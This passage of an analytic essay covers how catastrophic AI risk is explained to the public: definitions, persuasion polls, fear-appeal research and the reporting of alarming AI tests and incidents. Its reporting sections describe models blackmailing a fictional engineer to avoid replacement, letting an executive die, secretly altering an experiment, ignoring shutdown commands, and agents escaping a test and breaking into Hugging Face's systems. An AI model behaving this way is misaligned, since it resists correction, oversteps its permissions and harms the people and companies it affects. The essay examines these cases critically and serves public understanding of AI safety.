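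The evidence for this reassurance comes from far fewer than 8,255 people. It consists of brief interviews with 100 people, not all of whom discussed the same texts, and six focus groups with 36 people in all. Most of the other participants answered three online surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was at most a few months old. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, these surveys compared people who read a short text with people who read nothing. They included questions on bias, regulation and misconceptions such as "AI can feel emotions just like humans", but none on whether people could keep control of an advanced AI.

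FrameWorks chose its definition after a pilot survey of 250 people. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. Their answers improved, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But every participant read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from rating the statements a second time.

FrameWorks wanted people to see how AI can reproduce injustice and to support policies that prevent this, rather than to understand catastrophic AI risk. One of its examples is software that helps the police decide where to patrol. The software uses past arrest rates, which are high in many Black neighbourhoods partly because the police have patrolled them more heavily, so it sends more officers to the same places. People who think of AI as a robot that might wake up, or who think computers are neutral, are likely to miss this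 danger. The harm is also happening now, so FrameWorks has good reason to want people to stop talking about AI as a robot.

FrameWorks' emphasis on human choices also helps explain catastrophic AI risk. People decide which systems to build, how much to test them and what to connect them to, and competition between companies influences those decisions. In the surveys, two texts about human involvement lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%, compared with reading nothing. FrameWorks warns that people who hear its definition may conclude that AI is free of human error because it lacks human awareness. The institute therefore advises communicators to explain bias as well.

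### Not conscious, therefore safe?

The reassured participants seem to have reasoned that AI isn't conscious and therefore can't take over. The definition includes only the first claim. FrameWorks still counts the reassurance as a success because it attributes fears for humanity's survival to confusing AI with a human mind.

The main arguments for loss of control don't require an AI to feel anything. Every step in the usual story, from hiding an unintended goal to resisting being switched off, describes what the system does. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it could tell when people were watching and behave differently when they weren't. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, calls the question of sentience "completely irrelevant" to the danger.

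Some pessimists treat AI's difference from people as a reason to worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of reasoning, describes one argument that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, so its goals and methods could be beyond our imagination and we might not see the danger coming. Telling people that AI is nothing like a person could therefore comfort or alarm them, depending on what they already believe.

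Consciousness may still affect some of the risk. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that AI would be safer if its developers could prove that it was not conscious. An AI that believed it had feelings might decide that its own welfare counted for more than ours, and that replacing us was morally right. Even with such proof, according to the paper, other safety problems would remain and people could still use these systems in very dangerous ways.

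Nobody has a proof of that kind for today's systems. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) treats the uncertainty as the central problem for anyone trying to act responsibly towards AI that might be sentient. FrameWorks, by contrast, listed "AI can develop a consciousness" among the misconceptions in its surveys. That statement is about what AI could become, so it is hard to see how anyone could mark it wrong.

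The more serious difficulty is that a reader may take one sentence about consciousness as assurance that people will stay in control of AI. Experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report itself (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), and 29 countries nominated advisers to it.

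FrameWorks' material tends not to distinguish between two meanings of "people control AI". One is that people are responsible for AI because they decide to build, sell and regulate it, which is true. The other is that people could correct or stop any system once it was running, which is disputed.

FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), a toolkit for campaigners, advises against describing AI as if it had its own intentions and against leading with stories of an unstoppable force. The institute's concern is sensible, since people who think harm is inevitable have little reason to support regulation. But a communicator who followed the advice strictly could hardly explain the argument that AI could acquire its own goals in training, even to reject it.

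Wording alone may also matter less than the toolkit implies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed the answers of 718 people in the United States who had read about AI in either human-like or mechanical terms. For example, where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", the mechanical version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views, including on losing control of AI. Repeated exposure over years could have a larger effect.

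Another group in the same experiment read articles warning of AI's dangers and afterwards described a chatbot in more human terms. So a warning about catastrophic AI risk may encourage the idea that AI has a mind like ours, which FrameWorks is trying to dispel.

### A correction that avoids both errors

A correction needs to remove the idea that AI must come alive before it can be dangerous, without suggesting either that it is alive or that it is safe. A first draft might read:

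> Companies make AI systems by training computer programs on huge amounts of data, and people decide what to use them for. An AI system could become dangerous without waking up or having feelings, though many of us learned otherwise from films. A chess program plays to win without wanting anything. A far more powerful program could pursue the wrong aim in the same way, or help someone who wanted to do harm. Experts disagree about whether people would notice a wrong aim in time and be able to stop the program. What companies and governments do now could affect whether people succeed.

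The draft keeps FrameWorks' emphasis on data and human decisions. It mentions the myth once, explains why people believe it, and offers the chess program in its place. It makes no claim about whether AI is conscious. The handbook recommends ending on a plain fact, but the accurate ending here is that people disagree, so the draft states what they disagree about. A text written for FrameWorks' purpose would also need the policing example, because people don't expect a chess program to be prejudiced.

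A tester could ask perhaps ten people from the intended audience to think aloud as they read the draft. The remarks below are invented, but each shows a plausible way for the draft to fail.

| What a reader might say | What has gone wrong | A change to try |
|---|---|---|
| "So it's just a program, and they can turn it off." | The opening has reassured the reader on the disputed point | Mention the disagreement earlier |
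| "Some programmer typed in the wrong goal." | The reader thinks developers write every aim by hand | Explain that a system might pick up an aim in training that nobody chose |
| "It's going to wake up, then." | The film has made a stronger impression than the correction | Cut the film and begin with the chess program |
| "Chess never hurt anybody." | The comparison explains the aim but not the harm | Add what a powerful system might have access to |
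| "So the experts don't know anything." | The reader has taken one dispute for general ignorance | Add something that both sides accept |

The tester could then ask two questions that don't give away the answer. One is "What could go wrong with a system like this, if anything?" The other is "Suppose a company tells you that its new AI has no feelings. What does that tell you about whether it's safe?" Someone who understood the draft would answer the second question with something like "not much".

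The same questions would show whether FrameWorks' sentence gives readers a wrong belief. The team could randomly give readers either the definition or the draft, then count how many in each group conclude that an AI without feelings must be safe. This comparison would need far more than ten readers. Until someone runs it, the suspicion that the sentence misleads people rests on what FrameWorks reported about its reassured participants, who may have had better reasons than the brief records.

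### Arguments that moved people a little

Readers who understand the draft perfectly could end up more worried, less worried or just as worried as before, so their level of worry doesn't show whether they understood it. Researchers who test arguments about catastrophic AI risk have tended to measure worry rather than understanding.

AI Impacts, a research project, ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

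In the first poll, where each argument came with counterarguments underneath, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often still called the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the largest poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. A gap that large between the first two groups would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

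The researchers didn't randomly assign people within one poll to see counterarguments or not, so other differences between the polls may explain part of the reversal. But if the reversal is real, anyone who judges a text by how much it raises concern has an incentive to delete the other side's arguments, even though readers would then know less.

The results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or chose from buttons showing ranges. Estimates changed much more often with the slider, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who used the buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because seeing the options "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made a low answer feel more acceptable.

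One of the eleven arguments was a control. The researchers presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third highest for being compelling but third lowest for raising estimates of the risk. One reader of the results pointed out that it may be a compelling argument about music. If so, the ratings measured whether a passage sounded sensible, not whether it gave anyone a reason to fear extinction. Campaigns that choose messages by asking people which they find most convincing face the same problem.

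The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. People seem to have learned from it that experts put the risk at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who lowers an estimate from 20% after hearing the experts' figure has probably understood the argument well.

The researchers described the polls as small and informal, and they didn't check the data carefully. Field found something similar among AI experts, whose views shifted only slightly after they read texts on AI safety. The shift was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The experts generally liked the texts, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

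### An hour at Harvard

People's views shifted further at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

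About 180 people attended, and the two researchers could match the responses of 89 who had answered both surveys. Participants estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more.

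| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the point that a model trained on human writing might understand human values unusually well. But if each of the two had been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down one time in four, so we can't conclude much about experts from so few people.

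The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among people who had known only a little, and those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about the subject.

Newcomers may have felt surer because they had learned how the argument works, as people who learn an argument should. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could also make them feel surer, without their being able to say why. The survey didn't ask anyone to explain Soares's argument or name an objection to it, so its results can't show whether newcomers understood the argument or were only persuaded by the speaker.

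The survey had other weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt social pressure to give a higher figure afterwards. The survey had no comparison group, and the speaker helped report the results. The event was probably still more informative than most warnings, since it included an hour of argument and a questioner who pushed back.

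### What would show understanding

A good test has to ask people to use what they have read, not just remember it, because the people in the warehouse experiments remembered the correction and still blamed the liquids. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes how researchers detect this, by asking questions that don't mention the corrected fact but whose answers depend on it. The table applies the same idea to the draft on AI.

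| What to test | An example | A sign that the text has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the argument | "Why do some experts think an AI without feelings could be dangerous?" | The reader can say only that experts are worried |
| Using it in a new case | "A company proves that its AI isn't conscious. Could its staff always switch it off?" | The reader says yes because it isn't conscious |
| Telling misuse from loss of control | The reader decides which danger each remedy addresses, such as checks on who can buy laboratory materials | The reader thinks every remedy is about stopping bad people |
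| Knowing the other side | "What might an expert who isn't worried say?" | The reader can't answer, or says that such experts are paid to say it |
| Avoiding the opposite mistake | "True or false: experts agree that people will lose control of AI." | More people answer "true" after reading |
| Matching confidence to knowledge | The reader says how sure they are of each answer | Confidence rises on wrong answers as much as on right ones |

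The team could score the open-ended explanations against the expert model for coverage and accuracy, as in the radon interviews. Someone who did not write the text should write the questions.

To make the results easier to believe, researchers should randomly assign some participants to read about something unrelated, as a comparison group, and use the same answer format before and after. They should also repeat the test a few weeks later, since the effect may not last.

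The study should also measure opinion, but separately from comprehension. Hou and colleagues gave participants a reading test after each article and a different set of questions about their views. They used the reading test only to exclude people who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right. A study of the draft would need to treat comprehension scores as the main result instead.

Readers' answers about understanding and worry would be most useful together. If the text informs people fairly, readers who finish it less worried should score as well on understanding as those who finish it more worried. If only the newly worried score well, the text may have explained one side better than the other, or the questions may count agreement as understanding.

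## How should alarming AI tests and incidents be reported?

People are more likely to first hear about catastrophic AI risk from a report that a chatbot blackmailed an engineer, or that an AI system escaped from a laboratory and hacked a company, than from a carefully tested leaflet. Such a report can be accurate in every detail and still mislead if people can't tell whether researchers staged the event, or whether it happened once or every time.

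### Why one case can outweigh an argument

Reports of alarming AI tests and incidents are easier to accept than the argument that people might lose control of AI, because a listener only has to believe that something happened, not follow a long chain of reasoning. Such cases are also vivid and stir emotion, and people tend to assume that a few examples are typical, according to *When and why do people act on flawed science?* In one experiment, students choosing courses took the advice of a handful of other students but were not swayed by average ratings from hundreds.

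People also remember cases longer than statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%. If each initially moved beliefs by 20 points, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and about 14 points of the story's would remain the next day.

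Other research is mixed. Reviews have found stories more persuasive than statistics, but a meta-analysis and some experiments found the opposite, as *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* notes. Stories may have their greatest advantage when a threat is serious, according to *Narrative visualizations*, and that would include the threat of extinction.

A gripping case can mislead people because it may not be typical, or even true. People are less likely to notice a flawed conclusion when a news account of the research includes an anecdote. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people who heard false stories made less accurate judgements than people who received false numbers, and were more confident in those judgements. The effect seemed to appear even in people who said that the story hadn't influenced them.

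### Five questions about a case

Anyone who reports a case should answer five questions. Was it a staged test or a real event? What had people told the system to do? How often did it behave this way? What harm, if any, followed? Who is the source, and has anyone else checked the claim?

A report of alarming AI behavior should say whether it happened in a staged test or a real incident, because a test can show what a system is able to do, while an incident shows that someone's precautions failed. The report should also include the system's instructions, since a system that breaks a rule after being told to succeed at any cost may only be obeying. Readers also need to know how often the behavior occurred to tell whether it is common or a one-off. If nobody knows one of these details yet, the report should say so.

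In 2023, a story spread widely online about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone "killed" its operator. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described the simulation at a conference in Britain, but he later admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said that it was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. In his original account, the drone was then trained not to kill the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the story to the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference and later added a correction.

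So there was no test, no drone and no frequency to report. PolitiFact reported that Hamilton maintained nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but a thought experiment is an argument whose assumptions listeners can question, and people who believed the test had happened had no reason to question them. The correction probably did not undo the damage, since disproved claims continue to influence people particularly strongly when they come as emotional stories, according to ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a summary of the research by Musolff and colleagues.

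### The blackmail test

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long report on the model's testing. In one group of tests, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. They instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

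The model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of runs in which the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and did so more often when they implied that the values differed. The researchers had deliberately limited it to two options, blackmail or accepting being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

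The 84% is a conditional figure, like the forecasting panel's 10% probability of a catastrophe if progress is rapid. It measures how often the model chose blackmail in a situation researchers had built to produce it, and it can't show how often the model would blackmail someone in an office.

Anthropic concluded that its findings about the model did not amount to a major new risk, but it was judging its own product. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, had advised against deploying an early version at all. Anthropic attributed Apollo's test results largely to a flaw it said it later reduced, and Apollo did not repeat the tests on the finished model.

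In June, Anthropic's researchers ran the test on other companies' models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail 96% of the time, and the lowest rate was 79%, for DeepSeek-R1 (Fortune, 2025). These results show that the behaviour was not peculiar to one company. They may also mean that the scenario steered almost any model towards blackmail, which would be less alarming.

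News reports left out some of this. Ynetnews' headline *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* omits the test and turns an invented engineer into the model's creators, although the article describes the fictional company. In May, Fortune (2025) had included "in a fictional test" in its summary, but then wrote that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". The present tense makes a result from one scenario sound like a habit. "In a staged test, an AI model blackmailed an invented engineer to avoid replacement" avoids both problems and is no longer than Ynetnews' full headline.

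Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience of video makers, some of them supported by AI safety groups, that his film about the blackmail test flopped at first. It reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

The researchers have since used the word "murder" themselves, for a deliberately extreme version of the June test in which models could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. But the executive, like the engineer, was fictional, and a viewer scrolling past the title would not know that. Spartz's explanation of his success rests on one video, and he had nothing to compare it with, so the film may have taken off for other reasons. If he is right, though, video makers have an incentive to put the worst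 scenario in the title.

The story is also out of date. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this test. A speaker who still says that Claude blackmails people to stay switched on is describing an old model. It would be equally wrong to say that Anthropic has solved the problem. After training on similar scenarios, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those it had trained on. Anthropic adds that its checks can't yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

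### Are anecdotes evidence?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that the study of "scheming" relied too heavily on striking examples. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals people don't want it to have. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

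Summerfield and colleagues' main example from AI is a story about GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. In the usual version, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. They point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website because the model could not. No outsider has seen the full instructions, so it isn't clear whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

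Summerfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of the blackmail study, whose scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. A menacing cover story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. For example, a model told both to finish its work and to shut down sometimes ignores the shutdown command. Summerfield's group suggests comparing this with a model that is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the ignored shutdown command may be a result of conflicting instructions and not evidence of a threat to humanity.

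The critics do not claim that AI systems can't scheme, and say they want better research because they take the risk seriously. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched for cases outside the laboratory, accepts much of the criticism. It still concludes that the experiments point to behaviour that could become catastrophic as developers release more capable models.

One case refutes the claim that AI would never do such a thing. Rare behaviour can also matter at scale. A system that misbehaves in one task out of 100,000, and does ten million tasks a day, will misbehave about 100 times a day. This is a good reason to worry about rare behaviour, but only if someone has measured the rate, which is what the critics are asking for.

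A staged test can also warn people before anything has gone wrong, as a crash test does. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call their staged cases "early warning signs" and state at the outset that they are not real incidents. In one case, models played a research assistant in a fictional AI laboratory, working on an experiment that the assistant had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Another model did so once, and the other ten never did in a combined 200 runs.

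Lynch and colleagues add cautions that a headline would probably leave out. They were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to suit particular models, including Gemini. In 12 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that the scenario might be a test. By the formula they use for their margins of error, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to 16%.

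Some researchers would reply that with human survival at stake, it is safer to treat any suggestive case as proof. Summerfield and colleagues answer that judging the strength of evidence by what is at stake invites groupthink. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can reasonably act on weak evidence when the possible loss is enormous, as long as nobody describes the evidence as strong.

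### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The answers in the table below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's first account (OpenAI, 2026), its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

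| Question | Answer by the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staged or real? | OpenAI staged the test, but the break-in was real |
| What had people told the models? | To attack software in the test, with safeguards reduced; nobody directed them at Hugging Face |
| How often? | One break-in on this scale, plus a small number of accounts on other services that the models used without permission |
| What harm? | The models reached a limited amount of internal data and some credentials; Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models |
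| Who says so? | Both companies, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to examine one week of events |

The early accounts agreed on most of the facts but differed over who or what was to blame. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible, that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Five days later, OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", under a title about the two companies partnering to address it. By August, OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot". It also disclosed that month that one of its teams had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet without permission, which its July account had not mentioned.

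*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI in its headline, but OpenAI's announcement did not contain it. The phrase suggests that a machine turned on its makers. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, objected in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in the same report, stressed that the models had chosen their target with little human direction. Both points are accurate, and a reader who hears only one will misunderstand the event.

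*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the incident's immediate consequences were limited, and that the models' instructions and how long they had run were still unknown. Observers told Booth that this was the first real loss-of-control scenario, although people were able to stop the models. Booth also found that state laws require companies to report only incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The public therefore hears mainly about cases that companies choose to disclose or victims discover. METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The rate of such incidents can't be calculated without knowing how many tasks those agents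 carried out.

How an incident is described also affects which remedy people choose. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick argues that OpenAI described its own carelessness "in the register of awe", so that its apology doubled as an advertisement. Legislators who believe that story will want a kill switch, she writes, when the incident calls for outside audits and liability, because "someone left the door open". Her criticism of the tone is persuasive, but careful containment may not be enough. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find.

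### Dismissing a real event

Some people went further than Klonick and decided that nothing serious had happened. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that the public was divided over the announcement. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist who disclosed that their fiancé works at Anthropic, collected replies from social media. One called the affair a "marketing pitch", and another pointed out that the system was not sentient.

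Anyone who holds the marketing theory has to explain why Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Klonick accepts that a company can profit from a real accident. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, mocked OpenAI's statement in The National (2026), saying that his own press release after a computer crime would have been "written by lawyers, not my marketing team". He was criticising the tone and did not deny the crime. The remark about sentience rests on the same mistake as concluding that an AI without feelings must be safe.

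Earlier exaggerations may have made such dismissals easier. Someone who had learned that the killer drone never existed and that the blackmailed engineer was fictional could reasonably expect the next story to turn out the same way. This is a guess, since none of the people Platformer quoted gave it as their reason. But a listener who has learned to ask whether an event was staged can also ask this about the Hugging Face break-in, and will find that it was real.

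A one-sentence report could avoid both exaggeration and dismissal: "AI models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped the test and broke into another company, though no one had told them to."

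## Do frightening messages work?

Drew Spartz's film about the blackmail test became popular after he put "murder" in the title. But people who click on a frightening title may do nothing afterwards, and a campaigner who wants new laws needs them to act. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. Researchers have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health and safety.

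In this research, a fear appeal works if the people who see it move towards the attitude or action it recommends. A warning can work by that definition even if it is false, and fail even if it is true and frightens people. Experiments on persuasion can't settle whether it is fair to frighten people.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

The most widely used theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) illustrates it with road safety. A driver who sees a film of a fatal crash judges how bad such a crash would be and how likely he is to have one. If the threat seems minor or remote, he thinks no more about it, but if it seems serious, he becomes afraid and considers what he could do. His response then depends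 on whether he believes that driving slowly prevents crashes (response efficacy) and that he could manage to drive slowly (self-efficacy).

A driver who holds both beliefs will probably slow down. Witte calls this danger control, because the driver is acting on the risk of a crash. A driver who lacks either belief is just as frightened but sees no way to reduce the danger, so he reduces the fear instead. He may stop watching, or decide the film exaggerates. Witte calls this fear control and thought it could even make people behave worse than before.

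The householders who believed that radon ruins a house for good were in a similar position, and Morgan argued that not testing could be a rational choice for them. So people don't always avoid information to escape fear.

Coxon's post about AI described an enormous threat and gave ordinary readers nothing to do about it. According to Witte's theory, many of them would look for a reason to dismiss the warning. Campaigners have reason to be careful with this explanation because it flatters them. People who call a warning exaggerated may be managing their fear, but they may also be right.

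### What the experiments found on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 reports covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29, measured on the same scale as the effects of corrections. This means that a typical person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

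The effect varied with the message and the action it recommended.

| Type of message | Samples | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the action works, that people can do it, or both | 92 | 0.43 |
| Said neither | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 166 | 0.21 |
| Put more stress than the comparison message on both how bad the harm is and how likely the reader is to suffer it | 78 | 0.39 |
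| Put more stress on neither | 17 | 0.12 |
| Concerned driving | 27 | 0.11 |
| Concerned the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 |

The results support part of Witte's theory. Messages with a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of messages without one. But messages without one still had some effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

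They also looked at 21 samples in which researchers compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones. The extra fear made no detectable difference (*d* = −0.05). The studies were few and their results varied widely, but they give campaigners little reason to choose the most frightening version of a message.

The average effect may not hold for everyone. In one small experiment, a frightening message about drink-driving backfired among people strongly committed to the habit (*d* = −1.07), though with 45 participants, that could be partly chance. Across all the studies, participants' average age was 23, and researchers measured the outcome on the same day in about four-fifths of the samples. The studies also differed in many ways, so those with efficacy statements may have done better for some other reason. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015)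 that fear appeals were no "panacea" because the effect was small, and recommended also teaching people the skills they need to change.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) later separated the two kinds of efficacy in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, which combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and counted only effects on intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages that said the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they were able to do it made no difference (0.29 with the statement and 0.31 without).

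That doesn't show that self-efficacy is unimportant. Only one of the 84 reports varied the two kinds of statement independently, and a sentence such as "it'll be easy, don't worry" may not make anyone more confident. The evidence for response efficacy is better. In 19 comparisons, researchers added efficacy statements to some frightening messages and not others, and adding them had an effect of about 0.8. Bigsby and Albarracín advise always saying that the recommended action works, advice that assumes the action does work.

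In their breakdown by subject, fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about environmental or social problems had an effect of 0.06. The second figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues had found a larger effect for a similar category. But environmental and social problems are the subjects closest to catastrophic AI risk, because one person's action does little to reduce the danger.

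### The dispute over what counts as evidence

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) reviewed the experiments on fear appeals and concluded that the experiments do not support positive effects. They complained that health psychologists were promoting the method anyway.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, in every combination, and measured behaviour. Six experiments qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

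The 2018 article drew seven published replies (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021, *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*). In one of them, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff summarizes the critics' argument that no convincing experiment shows that frightening people changes their health behaviour unless they are already confident that they can change it, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit. Malouff agrees that experiments are valuable, but questions the critics' standard of evidence.

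The two camps are partly answering different questions. Tannenbaum's group asked whether frightening messages influence people on average, and counted a change of attitude as influence. Kok's group asked whether these messages change behavior, especially in people who doubt they can change. Six experiments are too few to show that frightening messages fail. The 248 samples mix opinions with actions, so they can't show that such messages work on smokers who doubt they can quit.

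Both sides accept that frightening messages work best when people believe they can deal with the threat. They disagree about what happens when people don't believe this, which is the case that matters most for AI. Tannenbaum's results suggest that fear appeals have a weak effect on these people, whereas Kok's group thinks the appeals may have no effect or may backfire.

Even the point of agreement is hard to confirm in a single trial. Moussaoui and colleagues adapted a Red Cross online course about diseases linked to smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity. They randomly assigned 230 people, most of them in Mexico, to watch videos about the dangers alone, or the same videos with practical advice before or after them. Intentions to change did not differ significantly between the three groups. The groups were too small to reveal a modest difference, but adding advice to a warning may not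 make people feel more capable.

People in that trial who felt more capable intended to change more, and people who wanted to avoid thinking about the diseases intended to change less. Witte's theory predicts both. But people who felt more capable were also more likely to say the information was exaggerated, which doesn't fit the theory.

### Intending and doing

Someone who watches a frightening film may intend to get vaccinated but never book the appointment. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies. Of the 38 that looked at intentions, 18 found that fear appeals raised them, and four found a negligible or negative effect. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

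Results also varied by country, with fear appeals raising intentions in 87.5% of the Chinese studies and a third of the American ones. These counts don't show how large each effect was. More than half of the studies drew on theories of framing, so some may have tested wording that was only slightly more negative and frightened nobody. Very few studies have checked whether fear gets people vaccinated, so campaigners can't conclude that it doesn't.

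There is some evidence elsewhere that frightening messages change behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing both the severity of a harm and the reader's own risk had an effect on behaviour alone of between 0.24 and 0.63. But researchers often relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and someone who has just been told that smoking kills has a motive to report smoking less.

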